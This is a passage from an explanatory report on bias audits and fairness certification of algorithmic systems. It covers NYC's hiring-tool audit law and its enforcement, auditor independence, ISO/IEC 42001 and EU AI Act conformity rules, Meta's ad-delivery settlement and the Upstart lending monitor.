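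Several large employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits of tools from the same vendor, HireVue, with many identical figures. The law allows employers to pool their data, so this may be legal, but a JetBlue applicant can't tell how much of the audit data came from JetBlue. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires.

### One problem or seventeen

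In the law's first two years, the city mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed this approach in a report published in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

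Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies, all of which had published something, came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore gives no estimate of how many other companies should have published but didn't. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations.

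The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very convincing, because its complaints line mostly sent callers elsewhere. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential problems.

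Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

The city's attitude has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a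 study of how these tools affect employees. It's too early to tell whether any of this has led more employers to publish honest audits.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Better enforcement would catch employers that publish nothing, but it wouldn't remove the auditor's reasons to be lenient. The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose someone else next year. An auditor who reports low ratios exposes the client to lawsuits.

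Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many had audited companies with which they already had a relationship. Some also sold advice on passing audits or on managing AI more generally, and two said this was more lucrative than the audits. Two interviewees pointed out that American law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. For some early audits, employers used another department of their own company and argued that it counted as independent.

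The rules also leave auditors a lot of discretion. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though all who discussed this denied doing it. Some auditors inferred ethnicity from names despite the ban. One client with no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women, as in the national population.

The interviews describe opportunities for dishonesty and a few bad practices, but nobody has shown that New York's auditors are generally dishonest. Some vendors refused to give data to auditors who wanted to do a proper job. Still, readers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, and a company can advertise that it has been audited in either case.

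Critics call this audit washing, and Gerchick and colleagues found examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when the sex or ethnicity of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. When the law took effect, some journalists wrongly reported that companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of bias.

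### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported the results to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years:

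1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of from the plant.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

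Because the plants were assigned at random, the new system almost certainly caused these improvements. But the main changes were made at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, and copying only the cheapest would be risky.

New York could similarly have employers pay a fixed fee to the city, which would assign an auditor at random and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits from the original records. An auditor who faked one audit would have an 80% chance of going undetected, but one who faked ten would have only an 11% chance.

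The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Technicians there could return to the same chimney and measure the same gas, whereas two honest bias auditors could get different ratios by choosing different periods or employers. The city would first have to specify which periods and employers auditors should use. Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution, which gave plants a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. In New York, an employer would not have to do anything even if an auditor truthfully reported a ratio of 0.5.

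### New laws in California and Connecticut

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about outside checks on AI. AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. Its 2025 draft required them to enroll with a state agency and meet independence rules, and gave the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 concerns private organizations that assess AI systems, and its 2025 draft let the state designate bodies to certify them. California bills often change before they pass, so the enacted versions may differ.

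A register of auditors would fill a gap, since New York doesn't know who its auditors are and can't easily connect complaints about the same one. But the drafts left out the central features of the Gujarat experiment. They still let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, and they didn't require a public body to repeat a random sample of the work. They also set no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools, and a California law can't change what New York requires.

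Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices, not audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). However, the state's courts and human rights commission may consider an employer's tests for bias when someone accuses the employer of discrimination. This gives employers a reason to test, while New York's law mostly makes them worry about the results.

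### When naming companies worked

The case for audits is stronger than New York's experience suggests. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe, and named the companies in the paper. The products made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

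In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test a few months later, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
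| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, were still making the kind of mistakes that the first audit had publicized. This is good evidence, though not proof, that naming companies can lead them to fix a problem. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, and five companies are a small sample. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so they may have improved more on those than on other faces.

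The researchers didn't need the companies' permission, money or records, and they chose the test themselves. They gave every product the same photographs, so customers could see which company's product performed worse. A New York employer's audit has almost none of these features. Outsiders also can't easily run a similar test on hiring tools, because vendors rarely let the public submit thousands of applications.

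Even so, the law has produced some new information. Gerchick and colleagues could count missing data and low ratios only because employers had to publish their tables. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had made clients document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. One described it as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

Gerchick and colleagues suggest several improvements for future audit laws. Employers would send every audit to the regulator, which would keep them in one public archive. Each audit would use the same machine-readable format and identify the version of the tool, and employers couldn't overwrite old results with new ones. Journalists and applicants could then see which tools keep producing low impact ratios and which employers have stopped reporting.

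## Certification schemes, standards and the EU's conformity assessment

In New York, nobody approves the auditors, and the law sets no standard that a system must meet to pass. Certification schemes try to provide both a standard and oversight of the auditors.

### From standard to certificate

A certificate that strangers can rely on usually comes at the end of a chain of steps:

1. A standards body or another organization publishes the requirements.
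2. An accreditation body, usually one per country with government backing, checks that a certifier is competent and impartial enough to apply them.
3. The certifier assesses the applicant and issues a certificate if it passes.
4. The certifier returns for shorter checks, typically once a year, known as surveillance visits.
5. If the holder stops meeting the requirements and doesn't fix the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate.

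A scheme can skip some of these steps and still issue impressive-looking certificates. If nobody accredits the certifiers, a company that fails with one certifier can try a more lenient one. If no holder ever loses its certificate, the yearly visits are probably a formality.

Even a complete chain can fail if the certifier examines the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants under a European certificate, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland regularly inspected its quality system. The company filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the inspectors, who mostly checked procedures and paperwork. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. Anyone relying on an AI certificate should therefore find out whether the certifier examined the product, the process of making it or the whole organization.

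### A score for the product

The procedure in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, described at the start, certifies a product. It combines several fairness measures into one number. For each protected attribute, such as sex, the examiner calculates

bias index = √[average of (measure − ideal value)²],

where the ideal value is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. The system as a whole then gets

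fairness score = 1 − √[average of (bias index)² across the protected attributes].

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0.9 or higher counts as fair. The paper uses five measures. Two compare the groups' shares of favorable outcomes in the training data, one as a difference and the other as a ratio. The other three are the gap in true positive rates, the gap in false positive rates and the average of these two gaps, all calculated from the model's decisions on test data.

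Suppose the hiring tool learned from past applicants of whom 50% in group A and 20% in group B were qualified. The difference is 0.3 from its ideal value, and the ratio, 0.4, is 0.6 from its ideal value. The tool's error rates are equal across groups, so the other three measures are perfect. With one protected attribute, the bias index is

√[(0.3² + 0.6² + 0 + 0 + 0)/5] = 0.3,

and the fairness score is 0.7, which is a clear fail. But if the software company refuses to share its training data, the examiner has to leave out the first two measures, and the same tool gets a perfect 1. The certificate should mention the missing checks, but a customer comparing two scores may not read that far.

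The paper's experiments show a similar problem. A model trained on German credit data scored 0.896, just below the pass mark. After the researchers balanced the data between men and women, the score rose to 0.914. Yet the gap in false positive rates grew from 13.3 to 16.7 percentage points, and the gap in true positive rates went from 6.8 points in favor of men to 8.9 in favor of women. All of the improvement came from the two measures of the training data. Based on the model's decisions alone, the score would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.888.

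The examiner also compares each measure with a tolerance band, which was 10 points in the experiments, and the false positive gap is outside it. The procedure doesn't specify what happens when the score and the band lead to different conclusions. It also doesn't include margins of error. The credit dataset covers only 1,000 people and the test used 15% of the data, so the changes may be due to chance.

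Avinash Agarwal, the paper's lead author, works at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that in 2023 published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. Under that standard, an assessor evaluates the risk of bias, then sets thresholds for the fairness measures, and then tests the system.

### Certifying processes and organizations

Other schemes examine how a company builds and runs a system as well as the system itself. IEEE, an international association of engineers, offers one called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The City of Vienna was one of the first organizations to receive its certification mark.

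ForHumanity, a nonprofit organization, writes audit criteria with the help of volunteers and trains auditors to apply them. An auditor should be able to answer each criterion with a yes or a no, as in a financial audit. This makes two auditors more likely to reach the same verdict, but it also favors questions about whether something exists. For example, if a criterion requires a company to choose a fairness measure and document its reasons, a company with poor reasons may get the same yes as one with good reasons.

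ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organizations. To be certified, a company needs an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to control its AI. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI.

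An employer whose software supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has some reason to think that the supplier looks for problems and assigns people to deal with them, but learns nothing about the hiring tool's error rates. Two suppliers that follow their own procedures could both be certified even if the gap in error rates between groups is 1 percentage point for one supplier's tool and 15 for the other's. ISO/IEC 42006 can make certifiers more consistent, but their certificates still aren't evidence about any particular model.

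### Trying to certify an art installation

Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a catalogue of questions for assessing individual AI systems. Its publishers had already used it in pilot assessments with companies. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applied it to a public system not designed for certification.

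The system was part of RIOT, an art installation in which visitors watch a film about a dangerous riot. A webcam records the visitor's face, and software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, which determines how the film continues. The researchers described the system and its life cycle, then rated its risks in six areas. They chose two of the medium-risk areas, reliability and fairness, for a detailed assessment.

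The system failed on both reliability and fairness. Its assessors thought it could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation, but fairness needed much more work because nobody had decided which groups to protect or how to measure their treatment.

The trial revealed more about the catalogue than about the installation. The artists hadn't disclosed which model they used, so the researchers assumed it was a standard one. The developers had moved on years earlier, so nobody could supply missing tests or repair faults. The researchers found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with nearly identical questions and little guidance on how to answer them. It also relies entirely on documents and does not require the assessor to examine the code.

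In the sequel, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the same team rebuilt the software and found a fault that the documents had not revealed. The old model was right about 54% of the time, which had seemed acceptable, but its confidence was only about 27%, even in its correct answers. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the four possible emotions would have a confidence of 25%.

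The new version passed the team's own assessment, even though it was right only 45.61% of the time for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The team couldn't find more pictures of old people to train it on, and reasoned that old people weren't the installation's main audience. This exception is defensible for an art project, and the team acknowledged that other uses would require a solution. But a company assessing its own product would be tempted to make the same kind of exception after seeing the results.

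### A bank pilot and fourteen interviews

*Context-specific certification of AI systems* describes a pilot in the financial industry in which a third party certifies a whole AI system. The paper proposes such certificates as an interim solution while legislation catches up. A case study like this can show whether a certifier and a financial company are able to complete the process. Finding out whether certification makes decisions fairer would require comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

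In *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) started with what practitioners want from a certificate. They interviewed 14 experts, mostly from companies that build language software, and derived six main criteria with 18 subcriteria from the transcripts. The criteria cover the certification process, governance, project planning, data, modeling and evaluation, and operations. A certifier would still have to turn these topics into requirements that a system can fail.

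The interviews suggest this would be difficult. Five experts favored versions of counterfactual fairness, in which changing a person's group doesn't change the result. Four favored equal selection rates after adjustment for legitimate factors, and six emphasized inclusiveness. Eight wanted the audit to be as comprehensive as possible, while four worried about putting small companies at a disadvantage. These last two concerns conflict because an audit can cost a company with ten customers almost as much as one with ten thousand.

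### What the AI Act requires of the data

These schemes are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require an assessment of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Its main provision on bias, Article 10, concerns data.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. But Article 10 doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify a fairness metric, so a provider could meet its duties while allowing a gap of 2 points or, if it can justify the larger gap, 10.

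To look for ethnic bias, a provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. It also extends this permission to deployers, so an employer can check the hiring tool for bias among its own applicants.

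Under these conditions, no other party may have access to the sensitive data, and the provider must delete it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Read literally, the ban on access would stop a provider from relying on the permission to give an outside certifier the records it needs to recalculate results by ethnicity. The certifier would have to find data elsewhere or let the provider run the tests. The ban protects applicants' privacy, but it could make fairness claims harder to verify.

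### Self-assessment and its exceptions

For its self-assessment, the company that makes the hiring tool checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and uses the technical documentation to check that the tool meets them too. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the tool in an EU database.

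Legislators limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with such systems. Sending every hiring tool through a handful of certifiers would have been slow and expensive. But their number may not grow much in the next few years, because the Act creates little demand for them. The 2026 regulation lets outside bodies seek approval in only one category from the Act's main high-risk list, biometric systems.

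Emotion recognition counts as biometric, so its providers need an outside assessor unless they have applied the official standards. A company selling the software behind the art installation could therefore face a stricter procedure than one selling software that decides who gets a job interview.

Providers can also decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document their reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants shouldn't qualify. However, nobody outside the company has to confirm the decision before the system goes on sale.

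A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or its purpose. If the hiring company's original documents describe monthly retraining and how much the results may change, versions retrained within those limits don't need a new assessment. If the company replaces the underlying language model without having planned to, and this affects compliance, the new version needs one. Providers can therefore make planned updates without repeating the assessment, but how strict the safeguard is depends on the limits they set for themselves.

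### When the rules apply

The 2026 regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of system | The rules apply from | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and welfare | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | An outside body, or the provider if it has applied the official standards |
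| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever assesses the product under existing law |
| Systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design | As above |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | As above |

The exemption for existing systems is broad. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design for years without an assessment, unless it changes the design significantly. The company therefore has a reason to keep an old model unchanged, even if the applicants have changed and a redesigned model would treat them more fairly. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to its customers, but someone has to notice the problem and bring a case.

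### The draft standard on bias

Companies can make their assessment easier by following harmonized standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. Authorities presume that a system built to these standards complies with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was in place.

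That standard is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the same legal presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an earlier draft of the standard, includes an annex that compares it with ISO/IEC 42001.

A draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, has been open for public comment since October. It will matter more for fairness because Article 10 leaves so much undecided. Napolitano (2026) describes its main requirements in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose a fairness measure and justify the choice. It must also set its tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile" that becomes part of the technical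 documentation.

Under the draft, a system is also presumed unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. This is the pessimist's presumption from the discussion of sample sizes, so if the draft is adopted in this form, a company shouldn't be able to get its hiring tool passed by testing it on very few people.

The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The required tests would therefore miss the 12-point gap that recruiters created in the earlier example. The software company could fairly argue that it has no control over its customers' recruiters, in which case someone else needs to be responsible for testing outcomes, most obviously the employer.

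### Who decides what is fair enough

Napolitano's main objection is that the companies still make the important choices and the people affected can't see them. The bias profile goes to the authorities, and a rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure or tolerance the provider chose, which makes a bad threshold hard to challenge.

The official summary of the draft, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports part of this criticism. The bias it covers includes whatever the provider and the deployer regard as unwanted, given what they have specified for the system. The summary doesn't mention applicants, but it does refer to the AI Act, so a company presumably can't make illegal discrimination acceptable by not regarding it as unwanted.

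Others doubt that standards bodies should settle such matters. *Standardised bias?* discusses whether standardization is feasible and legitimate where fundamental rights are at stake. Standards bodies are private organizations, and companies can usually afford to send more experts to them than charities or trade unions can. These bodies have plenty of experience with product safety, where engineers can agree on what counts as dangerous, but much less with discrimination.

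If the standard prescribed one measure and one tolerance, it would take over the case-by-case judgments that Wachter and colleagues want to leave to the courts. The draft avoids this by prescribing neither, but that leaves the first decision to companies. It does require them to write down their reasons, which is a real improvement on choosing a measure without explanation or after seeing the results.

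The secrecy is easier to fix. Public bodies that enforce equality law can already request a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authorities if they need it for their work. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, explains how to interpret the performance measures in that documentation. The EU could also require providers to publish the groups, measures, tolerances and results from each bias profile. Canada already publishes the results of its departments' assessments. Publishing the size of the hiring tool's error gaps would tell a competitor little about how the tool works.

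### Can weak certificates drive out strong ones?

Freiberger and Buchmann see certificates as a way to reduce information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about the product than the buyer. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. If buyers can't recognize a good car, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling.

The same could happen with hiring tools. Suppose a fair tool is worth €100,000 to an employer and costs €80,000 to supply, while an unfair one is worth €40,000 and costs €30,000. Half the tools on the market are fair. Employers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value of €70,000, so suppliers of fair tools lose money and leave. If a strict certificate costs €10,000 and only fair tools can get it, employers will pay €100,000 for a certified tool, and its supplier makes a profit of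 €10,000.

Now suppose another certifier charges €2,000 and passes everyone. If employers treat both certificates alike, suppliers of fair tools save €8,000 by choosing the cheaper one, and suppliers of unfair tools buy it too. The strict certifier then has no customers, although only its certificate distinguished fair tools from unfair ones. Half of the certified tools are now unfair, so employers again pay only €70,000 and the suppliers of fair tools leave after all.

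Benjamin Edelman, an economist, reported in 2011 that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, whose requirements were fairly easy to meet, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau didn't attract them in the same way. The study concerns privacy and consumer protection, so it can't show how common the effect would be for AI, but fairness certificates have the same weakness, since few buyers can check what they are based on.

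A strict certificate can survive if buyers recognize it. Accreditation helps by excluding the worst certifiers. Publishing the measured gaps helps more, because an employer can then see that one tool passed with a tolerance of 2 points and another with a tolerance of 15.

However, this assumes that employers want a fair tool and would pay for one. Applicants harmed by an unfair tool don't choose it and can rarely avoid it by applying elsewhere. Five of the experts Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed linked companies' adoption of certification to their corporate goals. An employer whose goal is protection from lawsuits will look for the cheapest certificate that might help in court.

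Large public buyers could raise that standard. A city that buys a hiring tool could refuse general certificates and have an accredited certifier test the tool on the city's own past applicants, using a measure and tolerance the city published beforehand. It could also require suppliers to disclose every failed certification attempt, so that it could see whether they had shopped around for a lenient certifier.

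## Long-term outside supervision: Facebook advertising and Upstart loans

A certifier typically checks on a company once a year. In each of two American cases, outsiders instead followed a single system for several years while the company kept changing it. One case concerned who sees housing advertisements on Facebook, and the other who gets a loan from Upstart, an online lender.

### The housing case against Meta

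On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered both targeting, the tools that let advertisers choose their audience, and delivery, in which Facebook's algorithm decides who in that audience sees the ad, even if the advertiser chose everyone in a city. The government alleged that the algorithm based this decision partly on traits such as race and sex.

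Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of its size. It also agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and to build a new delivery system. If the government found that system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. In January 2023, the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

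### How the Variance Reduction System works

Imana, Shen and colleagues give the clearest public description of Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). It works in five steps:

1. The system identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
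2. It calculates each group's share of all the ad views in that audience over those 30 days.
3. Once the housing ad is running, it calculates each group's share of the views of that ad.
4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. The settlement calls the result the variance, although it isn't what statisticians mean by that word.
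5. It changes the ad's bids for later viewers to bring the shares closer together, then measures again.

Suppose women account for half of the eligible audience's ad views, but 1,300 of the first 2,000 views of a housing ad go to women. Women's share is then 65% and men's is 35%, each 15 percentage points from its expected value, so the gap is ½ × (15 + 15), or 15 points. If the next 2,000 views are split equally, women's share falls to 57.5% and the gap to 7.5 points. To reduce the gap to 5 points, the system would instead have to deliver 1,100 of those 2,000 views to men.

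The bids matter because ads compete for every space on a user's screen. Meta ranks them by

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

If an advertiser bids 2 for an ad with a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02, the ad's value is 0.12, and it loses to a rival worth 0.14. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the value rises to 0.15 and the ad wins. Meta sets all these numbers, and advertisers never find out how much the system changed their bids.

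The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measured gap, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment usually shrinks the gap. To measure the gap, Meta uses the sex that people state in their profiles and estimates their ethnicity, with some error, from surname and zip code.

The comparison with the eligible audience leaves out bias in the advertiser's own targeting. If an advertiser could limit an ad to neighborhoods where few black people live, the system would reproduce that choice. Meta's targeting rules limit this. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories* page, updated in May 2026, housing advertisers can't select zip codes or a single sex, and in the United States they must include everything within at least 15 miles of any place they choose.

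### Targets and reported compliance

The targets set the share of housing ads that must have a gap below 10 points and the share that must have one below 5. The first column of results in the table comes from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and the second from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), both by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer. The figures are for ads with more than 1,000 views.

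| Gap | First target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10 points | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5 points | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated ethnicity, at most 10 points | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated ethnicity, at most 5 points | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the slightly lower targets for ads with at least 300 views. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the decimal, but this is limited evidence that the results were correct, because Meta supplied the totals for each ad and Guidehouse put them into the same formula. If Meta had miscounted the views, both would have got the same wrong answer.

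Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse ran an invented set of users and ads through Meta's procedure to see how sensitive the results were. One concern was the random noise that Meta adds to the ethnicity counts to protect users' privacy. In the 2023 test, the average gap was 5.0 points without the noise and 6.7 with it, so the noise probably made Meta's compliance look worse than it was. For a single ad, though, the measured gap ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 points over 30 runs on the same data. The totals across thousands of ads are therefore much more reliable than the figure for any single ad.

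Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the government's consent, and paid it, as Imana and colleagues note. Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, with the court deciding disputes, but Guidehouse worked from aggregate figures and synthetic data and ran no test ads.

### What the system did for people looking for a home

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran pairs of identical ads and labeled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Meta rejects housing ads without the label, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records.

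They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure gaps by race and 18 to measure gaps by sex. Without the system, the racial gap was above 10 points in all 18 pairs. With it, the gap was below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15. The gap by sex was usually below 5 points even without the system.

The racial result partly reflects the method. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads with the system switched on, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to that average. But the system clearly changed who saw the ads. The hair product ad, for example, got 60% to 65% of its views from black users without the system and about 43% to 44% with it.

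With the correction system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, it reached fewer people in both groups being compared. This is called leveling down, because the groups become more equal without either being better off.

The targets don't prevent this. They count views instead of people, so an ad counts as perfectly balanced if a hundred men see it once each and one woman sees it a hundred times. Upturn (2025), an American nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, adds that Meta didn't have to keep total views from falling.

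The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many people see it. Up to 19% of the larger ads may have an ethnic gap above 10 points, with no limit on the size of the gap. Imana and colleagues checked how much this could matter using 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 79% of all views. Meta could have exempted its biggest housing advertisers and still met the targets, though there is no evidence that it did.

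Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for black women, black men, white women and white men. In most of their tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did on the same budget. Ordinary advertisers usually don't know their audience's ethnicity, so Meta would have to split the campaigns for them, using the ethnicity estimates it already makes. The results suggest that Meta's system needn't reduce reach as much as it does, although a small test in one state can't show that this method would work for every housing ad in the country.

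### Outside the settlement's reach

The settlement covered only housing ads in the United States. Meta announced plans to go beyond this in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) and later voluntarily extended the system to American job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its views went to black users. That is closer to the result without the system than to the result for housing. They tested only one ad this way, but the difference suggests that the voluntary version was weaker than the one with legal targets.

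Napolitano reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated, and that France's equality regulator found the same in October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had placed job ads without targeting either sex. In France, women made up 93% of viewers of an ad for preschool teachers and 6% of viewers of one for mechanics. If half the eligible audience were women, these shares would differ from the eligible audience's by 43 and 44 percentage points, more than four times the looser limit for American housing ads.

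Meta rejected the French decision. It argued that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an ad, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. The comparison is weak, because anyone can pick up a sports magazine, but a woman who wants to become a mechanic can't choose to see the ads Facebook shows to men and probably won't know they exist.

Neither body is a court, and neither decision included targets or regular reports like the American ones. Meta had already shown in one country that it could measure and reduce such gaps, but it didn't then do the same for job ads elsewhere.

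### When the term ended

The obligation to meet the targets and the court's oversight were both due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period up to August 2024. The page dates from January 2025, so later reports may exist, but it has no results for the last 22 months of the term.

Some of the protections continued after the settlement ended. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), a developer announcement of July 29, 2026, still treats housing, job and financial ads as special categories with their own audience settings. It doesn't mention the Variance Reduction System, so it is not evidence that Meta still corrects delivery. Meta also has less reason to fear a second lawsuit if it stops, because the federal government is retreating from disparate-impact cases.

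### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's model used unusual information about borrowers, including their education, which raised concerns that it might disadvantage black applicants. The company and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, agreed to outside monitoring by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, which worked with two firms of analysts. Relman Colfax published four reports, from its *Initial Report of the Independent Monitor* (2021) to a final one in March 2024.

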